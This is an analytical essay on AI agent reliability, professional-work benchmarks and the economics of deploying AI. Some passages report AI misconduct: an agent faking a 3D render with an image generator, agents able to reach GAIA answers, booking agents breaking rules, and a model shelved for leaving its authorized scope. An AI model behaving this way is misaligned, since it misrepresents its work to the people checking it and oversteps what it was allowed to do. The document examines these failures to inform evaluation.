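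The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent talks to a customer and changes bookings in a database. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26.

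Each agent did every task five times, with the model's randomness setting at zero where the developer allowed it. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, caused faults in a fifth of the tool calls, and changed the formats of dates and field names. Afterwards they asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model, GPT-4o, read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

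Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages the two benchmarks, agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while their reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

The separate metrics are more useful than the total. Most agents coped well with crashed tools and changed formats, but many did worse when someone reworded a request. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Recent models broke far fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

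Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination improved only in some cases. On Princeton University's tracker, discrimination ranges from 0.54 to 0.75 across the 15 agents, and the most accurate agent ties with one of the weakest for the lowest value. The most accurate agent completed 80% of its tasks, but its confidence hardly distinguished those tasks from the ones it failed.

On τ-bench, a newer model succeeded about three times as often as an older one but was hardly more consistent. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, completed 20.5% of its tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.76, according to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*. GPT-5.2, released 21 months later, completed 60.3% with a consistency of 0.80, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2*. Haiku is still the worse choice because much of its consistency came from failing the same tasks every time, and it broke a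 rule in almost two thirds of them.

Before the final version, the team added four newer models and found two problems. The original formula for outcome consistency gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so an agent that succeeded in four runs was rated as inconsistent as one that succeeded in three. *New Paper*, a post about the preprint by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, used that formula for its reported range of 30% to 75%. With the corrected formula, the averages on the tracker range from 0.55 to 0.87. The team also found that agents could access the answers to GAIA questions, which were in the same directory as the questions and on websites the agents visited. The team then blocked access to the answers in both places.

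The main conclusion held up. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the tracker's newest flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Princeton University's page on GPT-5.5, *Agent*, gives the model reliability scores of 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, so it can't show whether the pattern still holds.

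### Objections to the Princeton results

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measure because current agents are far from 100% accuracy. A model that always succeeds is also consistent and predictable, but below that level, a steady agent and an erratic one with the same 60% average are very different products. I think this is right, although accuracy and reliability are less separate than they suggest. If an agent always reports its true average p as its confidence, that confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures, yet its Brier-based score is 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.84 at 80%. Some of the gain in predictability therefore comes automatically with accuracy.

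Reliability may also be the wrong goal for some products. Someone asking for birthday party ideas doesn't want the same ten every time. The team accepts this and suggests that users weight or drop metrics to suit the job.

Comparing the slopes of the two trends is harder to defend. Robustness is measured relative to the agent's own normal accuracy, so even poor agents score highly. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, got 0.98 on τ-bench. The overall reliability score therefore starts high and has little room to rise. Its distance from a perfect score shrinks from 0.31 for the lowest-scoring agent to 0.13 for the highest, which is less impressive than the change in accuracy but still progress. Metrics that started low and stayed low, such as discrimination on GAIA, are stronger evidence of slow progress.

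The tests were also small. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 trials, and even 130 independent trials without a failure would only support a claim of about 98% reliability. They can't be relied on to reveal a disaster that happens once in a thousand bookings. The team used one harness per benchmark and acknowledges that others might give different results. It didn't run the same tests on people, so we don't know how consistently a human airline clerk would handle the same request five times. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which builds on the Princeton framework, warns that rankings of agents change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge.

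### The cost of another nine

Engineers count reliability in nines: 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on driver assistance at Tesla for about five years, calls the work of adding nines the "march of nines". In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that each further nine takes about the same amount of work. He estimated that his team added two or three nines while he was there.

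In a thousand bookings, raising reliability from 90% to 99% prevents 90 failures, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% prevents nine more. If both improvements take the same work, the second takes ten times as much work per failure prevented.

In their post, Rabanser and colleagues expect the same of AI agents. They admit that a straight line through their data would take agents to perfect reliability in three years, but they don't expect progress to be linear. The forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. Suppose a failure rate falls from 30% to 20% in two years. If it keeps losing five points a year, it will reach zero in another four years. If it instead keeps falling by a third every two years, it will still be about 9% after those four years, and will take about 15 years to reach 1%. Rabanser and colleagues think autonomous work in high-stakes settings needs three to five nines of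 reliability (99.9% to 99.999%) before unpredictable failures stop mattering, and that agents built on language models aren't on course to reach that level.

Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, progress need not be slow, because the work may be speeding up. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. In Ord's model, each doubling roughly halves the failure rate on a task of fixed length once failures are rare, so another nine would take 3.3 doublings, or 14 months. With the flatter curve of Claude Opus 4.5, going from 90% to 99% would take almost six doublings, or about 25 months. Both estimates make the large assumptions that the trend continues and that METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. Still, they show that someone can accept Karpathy's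 account and expect two more nines within a few years.

### When an unreliable system still pays

A service can make money well before it has three nines if somebody checks its work. Suppose that a person charges $100 for a job. An AI attempt costs $2 and succeeds 60% of the time, and checking the result costs $15. If the attempt fails, the customer pays the person to do the job after all. The expected cost is

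$2 + $15 + 0.4 × $100 = $57,

so the customer saves $43 a job with a system that fails 40% of the time. Now suppose that the work is harder to check, at $50 a job, and that the AI succeeds only 40% of the time:

$2 + $50 + 0.6 × $100 = $112.

The customer would do better to hire the person at once.

Trying the AI first saves money if its success rate is higher than the combined cost of attempting and checking, divided by what the person charges. The threshold is 17% in the first case and 52% in the second. Cutting the cost of checking from $50 to $25 would save as much per job as raising the success rate by 25 percentage points, and may be much easier.

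Cheap checking also makes erratic behaviour less of a problem. If attempts are independent, the customer in the first case can keep trying until one works, at an average cost of $17 / 0.6, or about $28, and so benefits from a high pass@k. But if the agent always fails at the same jobs, repeated attempts waste money.

All this assumes the checker catches every failure. If she misses one in ten in the first case, 4% of jobs go out wrong. If each does $400 of damage, the expected cost rises from $57 to $69, which still saves money. At $2,000 each, it rises to $133, and the saving is gone.

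This explains why AI first takes over work that is easy to check. A programmer can run a set of tests on new code in seconds, and anyone can check an illustration at a glance. But to check a summary of 500 pages of contracts for omissions, a lawyer may have to read all 500 pages, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Yudkowsky also expects AI to learn best where there is a quick, definite test, so jobs with such a test are likely to have a high success rate as well as being easy to check.

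Rabanser and colleagues make a related distinction between augmentation, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, and automation, where nobody does. They note that coding assistants became popular despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the suggested code before it goes into the product. In their view, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but is unacceptable working alone. The contrast is a little too sharp, since a company can let an agent work alone on jobs where mistakes do little harm, such as sorting holiday photos.

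The easiest check would be to use the agent's own confidence ratings. If they reliably flagged the jobs it had probably got wrong, a person could check only those. Discrimination measures this ability, so its slow progress matters commercially. On τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance at identifying failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had a modest ability to do so.

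### Failures that a correct result can hide

Checking the result can catch a wrong answer but may miss a forbidden action along the way. A booking agent might reserve the right hotel after reading another customer's emails to find a discount code. The confirmation would look correct, so catching the problem would require examining everything the agent did, which takes far more work than checking the booking. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends measuring the whole task for this reason. It adds that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm and a few are catastrophic, so the average is a poor guide to the worst failures.

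OpenAI faced this kind of failure with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October 2026. On 28 September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company was shelving the model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope, the limits on what it may do during a task. A model can break those limits and still complete the task, so a higher success rate wouldn't have solved the problem.

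Showing that a later model stays within its authorized scope also takes a lot of testing. To support a claim that an agent leaves that scope in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, a company needs about 300,000 runs without a violation, and a person or a program has to read the full record of each run. At that scale, another language model would probably do much of the reading, and its own error rate would then need testing.

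## Tests on paid professional work

An agent can be consistent and still produce work that nobody would buy. Several tests measure whether an AI's work would satisfy a client or an employer. Some use projects that people did for money, and others use tasks that experts wrote to resemble their own jobs. These tests resemble the market more closely than a demonstration does because they judge the AI's work against a professional's rather than by whether it impresses an audience.

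### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns about the risks of AI, and the data company Scale AI launched the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) describes the benchmark's 240 projects, most of which came from freelancers on Upwork. Each consists of a client's brief, the files needed for the job and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours, which raises the average to 29 hours and $633. The team keeps 230 projects private so that developers can't train their models on them.

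The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The researchers left out jobs that involve dealing with the client, working in a team or waiting to see whether the work succeeded. They also left out work that judges can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming.

Three people compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

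Mazeika and colleagues report that judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems, because almost every deliverable failed. Two judges who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would agree 94% of the time. The team also rechecked every deliverable the judges had accepted, which is more reassuring.

### How a deliverable fails

At launch, Manus had the highest automation rate of the six agents, at 2.5%. It completed $1,720 worth of work out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so its few successes were mostly on cheaper projects. Across the agents, about 46% of deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupted or unusable files. One agent sent an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other projects, houses looked different from one view to the next.

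Newer models fail less crudely. In one project, a client wants a copy of an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone, which is pointed at both ends, instead of the original rectangular emerald cut. The freelancer has to turn a photo and a table of measurements into a 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows the ring that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 designed in mid-2026. It is much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone look carelessly rounded, and a client wouldn't accept it as finished work.

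Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering its own 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. Anyone who looked only at the picture could have missed this.

AI judges miss such things too. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it to match human verdicts on earlier models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people had accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. To catch the bathroom fake, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which current agents do badly. A company that uses one AI to check another's design work is therefore likely to overestimate the quality of that work.

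### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Date | Best result | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some reports, including the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, give Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that judges had scored only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. These figures imply 35 successes. The figure to use is the current 15.8%, which Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also gives. It fits 38 successes in 240, so judges probably accepted three of the remaining 22 deliverables.

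The November result comes from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the leaderboard of 10 November. Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.9% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 17.1%. With 240 projects, chance can move the top score by about six points either way, which is too little to explain a 20-point lead. But without Fable 5.2, the record would have risen only from 15.8% to 21.3% since July.

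Better harnesses may explain part of the earlier rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organization Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026), reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticized each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the agent that produced it then revised it.

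More time and software can't explain most of the rise, though, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had a longer limit and more programs and scored only about 4%. The critic's contribution is less clear because the Center for AI Safety has not published scores with and without it.

The spending limit per project also rose, from $30 at launch, according to Scale Labs, to $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on every project, each accepted deliverable would have cost about $950, well above the average price of the freelancers' work. The actual cost was lower because the limit was set high enough for most projects to finish below it. Neither the $950 nor the actual cost includes the client's own checking.

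### GDPval, APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam

OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of occupations. It includes 44 occupations, all with largely digital work, from the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a customer from a spreadsheet of prices. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

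*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports that the best models of late 2025 matched or beat the professional in just under half of these comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Two equally good professionals with the same share of ties would each score 57%, so graders preferred the model's work overall. One weakness is that about 5% of the tasks require forecasts for periods that are now over, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

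For its APEX-Agents benchmark, the company Mercor had professionals write 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. An agent may have to work out what shareholders would receive if a company became a real-estate investment trust, using a folder that also contains files about unrelated companies. A language model then grades the answer by checking it against a list of required facts. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in February, at 30%. Language models were used to make the tasks harder, so they may be more difficult than the work a banker or lawyer does on an average day.

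| Test | Source of the tasks | Average time for a person | Who judges | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers' past projects | 29 hours | People, against a professional's work | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| GDPval | Experts in 44 occupations | 7 hours | Experts, against a professional's work | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Bankers, consultants and lawyers | 2 hours | A language model, against a list of facts | 30% (February 2026) |

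Agents' Last Exam sets long tasks with outcomes that an examiner can verify, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. This avoids the disputes about taste that could arise over an engagement ring, which has no definite test, but it also favours the kind of work at which Yudkowsky expects AI to improve fastest.

The same article reports that when Anthropic's safeguards block a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 may answer instead, which complicates testing. This happened on about 8% of the tasks in one index by Artificial Analysis. Vals AI, another testing company, therefore published two sets of scores. One includes the substitute's answers, which is closer to what a customer gets, and the other counts every refusal as a failure, which is closer to what Fable 5 does on its own.

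### Why one model can score 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index at a medium setting. The difference in settings can hardly explain a gap of almost 70 points.

Task length doesn't seem to explain the gap in scores. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, and models scored far lower on it than on GDPval. Within the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. For example, the models tested couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but a model can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. For this reason, the center doesn't use time horizons for these projects.

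The comparison rules don't explain the gap either, since the Remote Labor Index's rule is, if anything, more lenient than GDPval's. A GDPval grader who slightly prefers the professional's work marks the model's as a loss. On the Remote Labor Index, a slightly worse deliverable can still pass if it meets the brief as well as the professional's does and a client would accept it.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the disagreement between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to the content and context of their tasks. Both tests, however, supply only what the task needs. Context matters for APEX-Agents, where the agent has to ignore irrelevant files.

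That leaves the content of the work as the most likely main cause. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, delivered as text, spreadsheets or slides. Most of the freelance projects produce something to look at or listen to, such as a video or a 3D model. Models are generally weaker at this kind of work, and they also have to operate the software. Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux computers used in the test, so an agent has to use a less capable program. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the hardest projects are still those with many files that must be consistent with each other, such as a 3D house that has to look right from every side.

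A firm that wants reports written should therefore give more weight to GDPval, and an animation studio to the Remote Labor Index. Ali and colleagues, who work in banking, accounting and the chip industry, argue that neither benchmark is enough to decide whether to deploy a system. Whether a credit analyst can rely on an AI's analysis depends on her bank's documents, its credit policy and how much time its reviewers have. They would use GDPval to shortlist models and then test those on the bank's own work.

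### Tasks and whole jobs

Brand and Burnham think even a perfect score on these tests would not show that AI could do a whole job. In each test, the agent gets a single set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result. An employee also has to find out what her boss wants, notice when a request conflicts with company policy and change course after a meeting. They expect that if AI mastered the isolated tasks, people would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers who use coding agents already do.

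This argument is strongest for salaried office jobs. Brand and Burnham acknowledge that freelancers often do get a short brief and a few files from a stranger. The test closely resembles the work of a designer who sells logos online. It is much less like the work of a project manager, which the Remote Labor Index excludes.

Epoch AI has since tested AI models on less tidy work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, used tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and the models had to gather the context themselves. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the test covered six models and 11 tasks, and that the answer to whether AI can automate Epoch is "not yet". The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average.

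They may have finished fewer than 65% of the tasks, because a score can include credit for partly finished work. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% with partial credit but completed only 20.6% of tasks. The difference matters to employers because they still need someone to finish incomplete work, such as a report that is two thirds written.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the speed of improvement matters more than the present level. By July, the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen about sixfold in less than a year. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 464* that the best scores on the first version of OSWorld also rose, from about 30% to about 75% in roughly a year. He accepts that people will find new tasks that AI can't do, but bets that AI will learn economically useful work faster than people can find such tasks. He asks what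 will happen to online employment when the best Remote Labor Index score reaches 80%.

Clark's company makes the leading model, but outsiders ran the test. The score has more than doubled since he wrote. Anyone who dismissed AI freelancing in 2025 because the rate was 2.5% made a poor forecast. The rapid improvement is much weaker evidence about work the test leaves out, such as calming an angry client. Even a rise from 41% to 100% on these projects wouldn't show whether a system can do that work.

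Mazeika and colleagues reply that an AI able to do all current remote work, if it had not merely been fitted to the test, would probably have enough general ability to learn new jobs too. The range of projects makes this inference more plausible than one from a theorem. But their reply is about an AI that can do all remote work, including the kinds that the index excludes.

### Two ways to extend the same trend

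The Center for AI Safety says the best score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people, Welingelichte Kringen reported. The doubling time is right for the past year. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 12.5 months is a factor of 16.5, or one doubling every 3.09 months. If that continued, the score t months after November 2026 would be

p(t) = 41.3% × 2^(t/3.09).

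This is exponential growth, and it would pass 100% in March 2027, which is impossible. A logistic curve avoids the problem. It looks almost exponential at first and then flattens as it approaches a ceiling L:

p(t) = L / (1 + ((L − 41.3%) / 41.3%) × 2^(−t/d)).

Here d is the time p/(L − p) takes to double. This is the ratio of the score to the room left above it. Fitting the curve to the same two scores gives d = 2.62 months for a ceiling of 100%. The ceiling could be lower if some projects need abilities that current methods don't provide. With an illustrative ceiling of 60%, d is 2.21 months.

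| Date | Exponential | Logistic, 100% ceiling | Logistic, 60% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 (actual score: 15.8%) | 15% | 18% | 21% |
| February 2027 | 81% | 61% | 51% |
| May 2027 | 159% | 78% | 56% |
| November 2027 | 610% | 94% | 59% |
| November 2028 | 9,000% | 99.8% | 60% |

The July score isn't enough to tell which curve is right. Chance alone could move it by almost five points either way, a range that includes the first two curves' predictions and nearly reaches the third's. For two years out, though, the exponential forecast is absurd, while the logistic forecasts range from 60% to almost 100%, depending on a ceiling that nobody has measured.

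The starting points are uncertain too. If a better harness had raised the launch score to 5%, the doubling time would be 4.1 months. It would be about the same if Fable 5.2 were left out and Opus 5.5 held the record.

A forecaster can learn more about the ceiling by looking at which projects still fail. A ceiling of 60% becomes less likely if newer models begin to transcribe music and produce consistent building plans, and more likely if they only get better at logos and reports. The February score may not show which of the two logistic curves is right, since they will be only ten points apart then, but the gap will be 35 points by November 2027.

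## What deployment has yielded, and why it trails capability

We now have a good deal of evidence about whether paid AI services can cover their costs (step four of the five-step argument), but much less about whether AI will change the economy by a stated date (step five).

### What customers pay

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling the shares that began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Auditors must check the annual figures in a US prospectus, but quarterly figures are usually unaudited. The annual figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and the second- and third-quarter figures come from The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. The first-quarter figures are the first-half figures minus those for the second quarter.

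| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | −$2.98 billion | $7.72 |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | −$8.06 billion | $1.76 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | −$1.67 billion | $0.35 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion | None |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$0.57 billion | $0.03 |

In 2024, Anthropic spent almost nine dollars for every dollar it took in. By mid-2026 it was roughly breaking even, though its costs include research on future models as well as the service customers use today. This is strong evidence for step four, but only for one company, whose sales depend heavily on its programming tool.

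Anthropic returned to a loss in the third quarter, but it would have made about $1.4 billion without $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It also bought extra computing power under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. The much larger net loss of $104 billion over nine months includes a $94 billion accounting charge related to financing agreements, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. That charge has almost nothing to do with whether revenue from Claude covers its costs.

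OpenAI is further than Anthropic from covering its costs. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to an unnamed source cited by Bloomberg (*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, The Straits Times). Its operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so it spent about two dollars for each dollar of revenue. The two companies' revenues aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026).

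Companies often quote annualized revenue instead, which projects the current pace of sales over 12 months. Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026) warns that this differs from the revenue a company records. In September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources for its figure, but later reports put the September pace at about $50 billion. Brockman has said that OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by 70% during the third quarter. If it grew steadily and ended at $50 billion, revenue for the quarter would have been about $10.6 billion, close to the reported total. Ending at $70 billion would imply almost $15 billion, so the lower estimate fits much better.

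OpenAI's growth then stalled. Its annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, almost 20% below its internal target, according to a Guardian report cited in NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

Anthropic's present accounts also don't show whether it can afford its purchase commitments, which total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the amount due within 12 months at $69.8 billion, slightly more than a full year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Investors evidently expect the company to grow enough to meet these commitments, since they valued it at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting all potential shares. But a share price is a forecast, so it belongs with the predictions of AGI rather than with the deployed value.

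The two companies' annualized third-quarter revenue is about $108 billion, roughly 0.1% of world output. Anthropic's prospectus predicts that AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy". Saini and Wang quote the full sentence in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, and it contains no date.

### What each measure leaves out

Revenue measures what customers pay, which may be more or less than what they gain. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, even though customers used its models more. Revenue can also exceed what customers gain, since a bank that abandons a chatbot after a six-month trial adds as much revenue during those months as a bank that relies on it.

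Repeat purchases help to tell the two banks apart. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Some may be spending out of fear of falling behind, and five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. But firms rarely increase a budget ninefold for something none of their staff finds useful.

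User counts include people who pay nothing. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying users, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies a weekly total of almost 1.2 billion. Apart from some advertising, OpenAI's revenue barely reflects any value the other 91.5% get from ChatGPT. That value may be small for some of them, since a single request for a recipe is enough to count as a weekly user.

Counts of firms have the same weakness, since a firm in which one clerk drafts emails with ChatGPT counts as much as one that has handed over its whole customer service to AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI, as measured by the US Census Bureau's question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach 50%. Surveys of workers come closer to measuring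 use. Margondai and colleagues cite a Pew survey from late 2025 in which 21% of US workers said that AI did at least some of their work, up from 16% a year earlier.

Output is the number of things produced, whether or not anyone needed them. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. This figure doesn't measure how much sooner the company finished its products, or how much time its engineers spent correcting the code.

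In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their operating profit. The figure was 39% in its 2025 survey, when 88% of firms used AI in at least one part of the business, as Ali and colleagues note. Use has spread widely, but the share of firms reporting an effect on profit has not risen. The survey question doesn't measure the size of the effect, and executives have to guess what profits would have been without AI. Competition can also hide a real gain. If every accountancy firm halves the time a tax return takes and then halves its fees, clients benefit and no firm's profit changes.

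Productivity, or output per hour worked, is the most relevant measure for step five. Field studies have found clear gains on single tasks. Ali and colleagues cite one in which customer-support staff resolved 14% more issues per hour and another in which professionals wrote 40% faster. These figures cover only the part of the job that the researchers timed. An employee who writes a report 40% faster may still wait just as long for her manager to approve it.

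### What happened when programmers used AI

AI companies have had some of their greatest commercial success in programming, and researchers have studied it closely. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw determined whether they could use AI.

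The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown is a poor guide to programming in general, because the participants knew their code intimately, their projects had high standards, and the tools have improved a great deal since. Their error in judging their own speed is still relevant, because so many claims about AI's benefits come from asking people how much time it saves them. In a pilot at a global bank, for example, Ali and colleagues report that the time analysts spent refining each procedure document fell from 27.4 hours to 2.9. But the 27.4 hours is an estimate, and their own method accepts practitioners' estimates from memory for choosing projects but requires timed comparisons on matched tasks for any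 claim about value.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original group now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and new recruits finished 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included zero, running from 38% faster to 9% slower for the original group and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new recruits.

These figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. If AI helps most with those tasks, the trial measured only its effect on tasks where it helps less. METR concluded that the speed-up was likely larger than it had measured, but that the data were too weak to estimate how much larger, and it changed the trial's design. Such trials get harder to run as AI gets better, because fewer people will agree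 to work without it.

Later studies count output instead. A July 2026 study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found that their number of pull requests was 2.09 times the baseline. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues usually review before accepting. Developers can submit a week's work as one request or ten, so the count is an imperfect measure even of how much code they write.

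Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. At the upper end, each release therefore involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

### Between the code and the product

Some of that extra activity may be waste, such as code that developers generate and throw away. But a gap this large could arise without any waste, because besides writing code, somebody has to decide what to build, review the changes, test the whole program and fix whatever breaks.

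Suppose that writing code takes a share s of the time needed for a release. If writing becomes k times as fast and the other work takes as long as before, the number of releases rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With k = 2.8, releases rise by 30% if coding was originally 36% of the work. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team would produce only 56% more releases, because the other 64% of the work would remain. The calculation shows how a large gain at one stage can become a modest gain in finished products. The 36% isn't an estimate of how programmers spend their time, because Demirer and colleagues measured activity, not speed.

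Work is likely to pile up at code review. A team might produce 40 pull requests a week and have reviewers who can handle 50. If AI more than doubles production to 84, the team can still accept at most 50 a week, a gain of 25%, and the queue grows by 34 every week. Its managers can hire more reviewers, ask for fewer pull requests, or accept changes without review.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose a general theory of this problem. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on how much time qualified people have. As the gap between these costs widens, companies can produce more work that nobody can afford to check. The theory fits the early success of AI in work that is quick to check. It also implies that a better model can make the problem worse by producing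 more work that looks right.

Catalini and colleagues offer a model rather than measurements, and it assumes that checking AI output will remain slow. Where software can do the checking, as with the Lean proofs, this limit largely disappears. They reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the checker may miss the same errors. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge, which was too lenient, is evidence for their point. Despite this caution, in February 2026 Catalini and colleagues expected AI to transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months. The earlier date is about two months away.

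The flat downloads suggest a loss at the last stage, which faster review wouldn't fix because people have limited time for new software. If developers release 30% more programs but the public installs the same number as before, the extra programs have added little deployed value so far, although some may gain users later.

### Do 95% of pilots fail?

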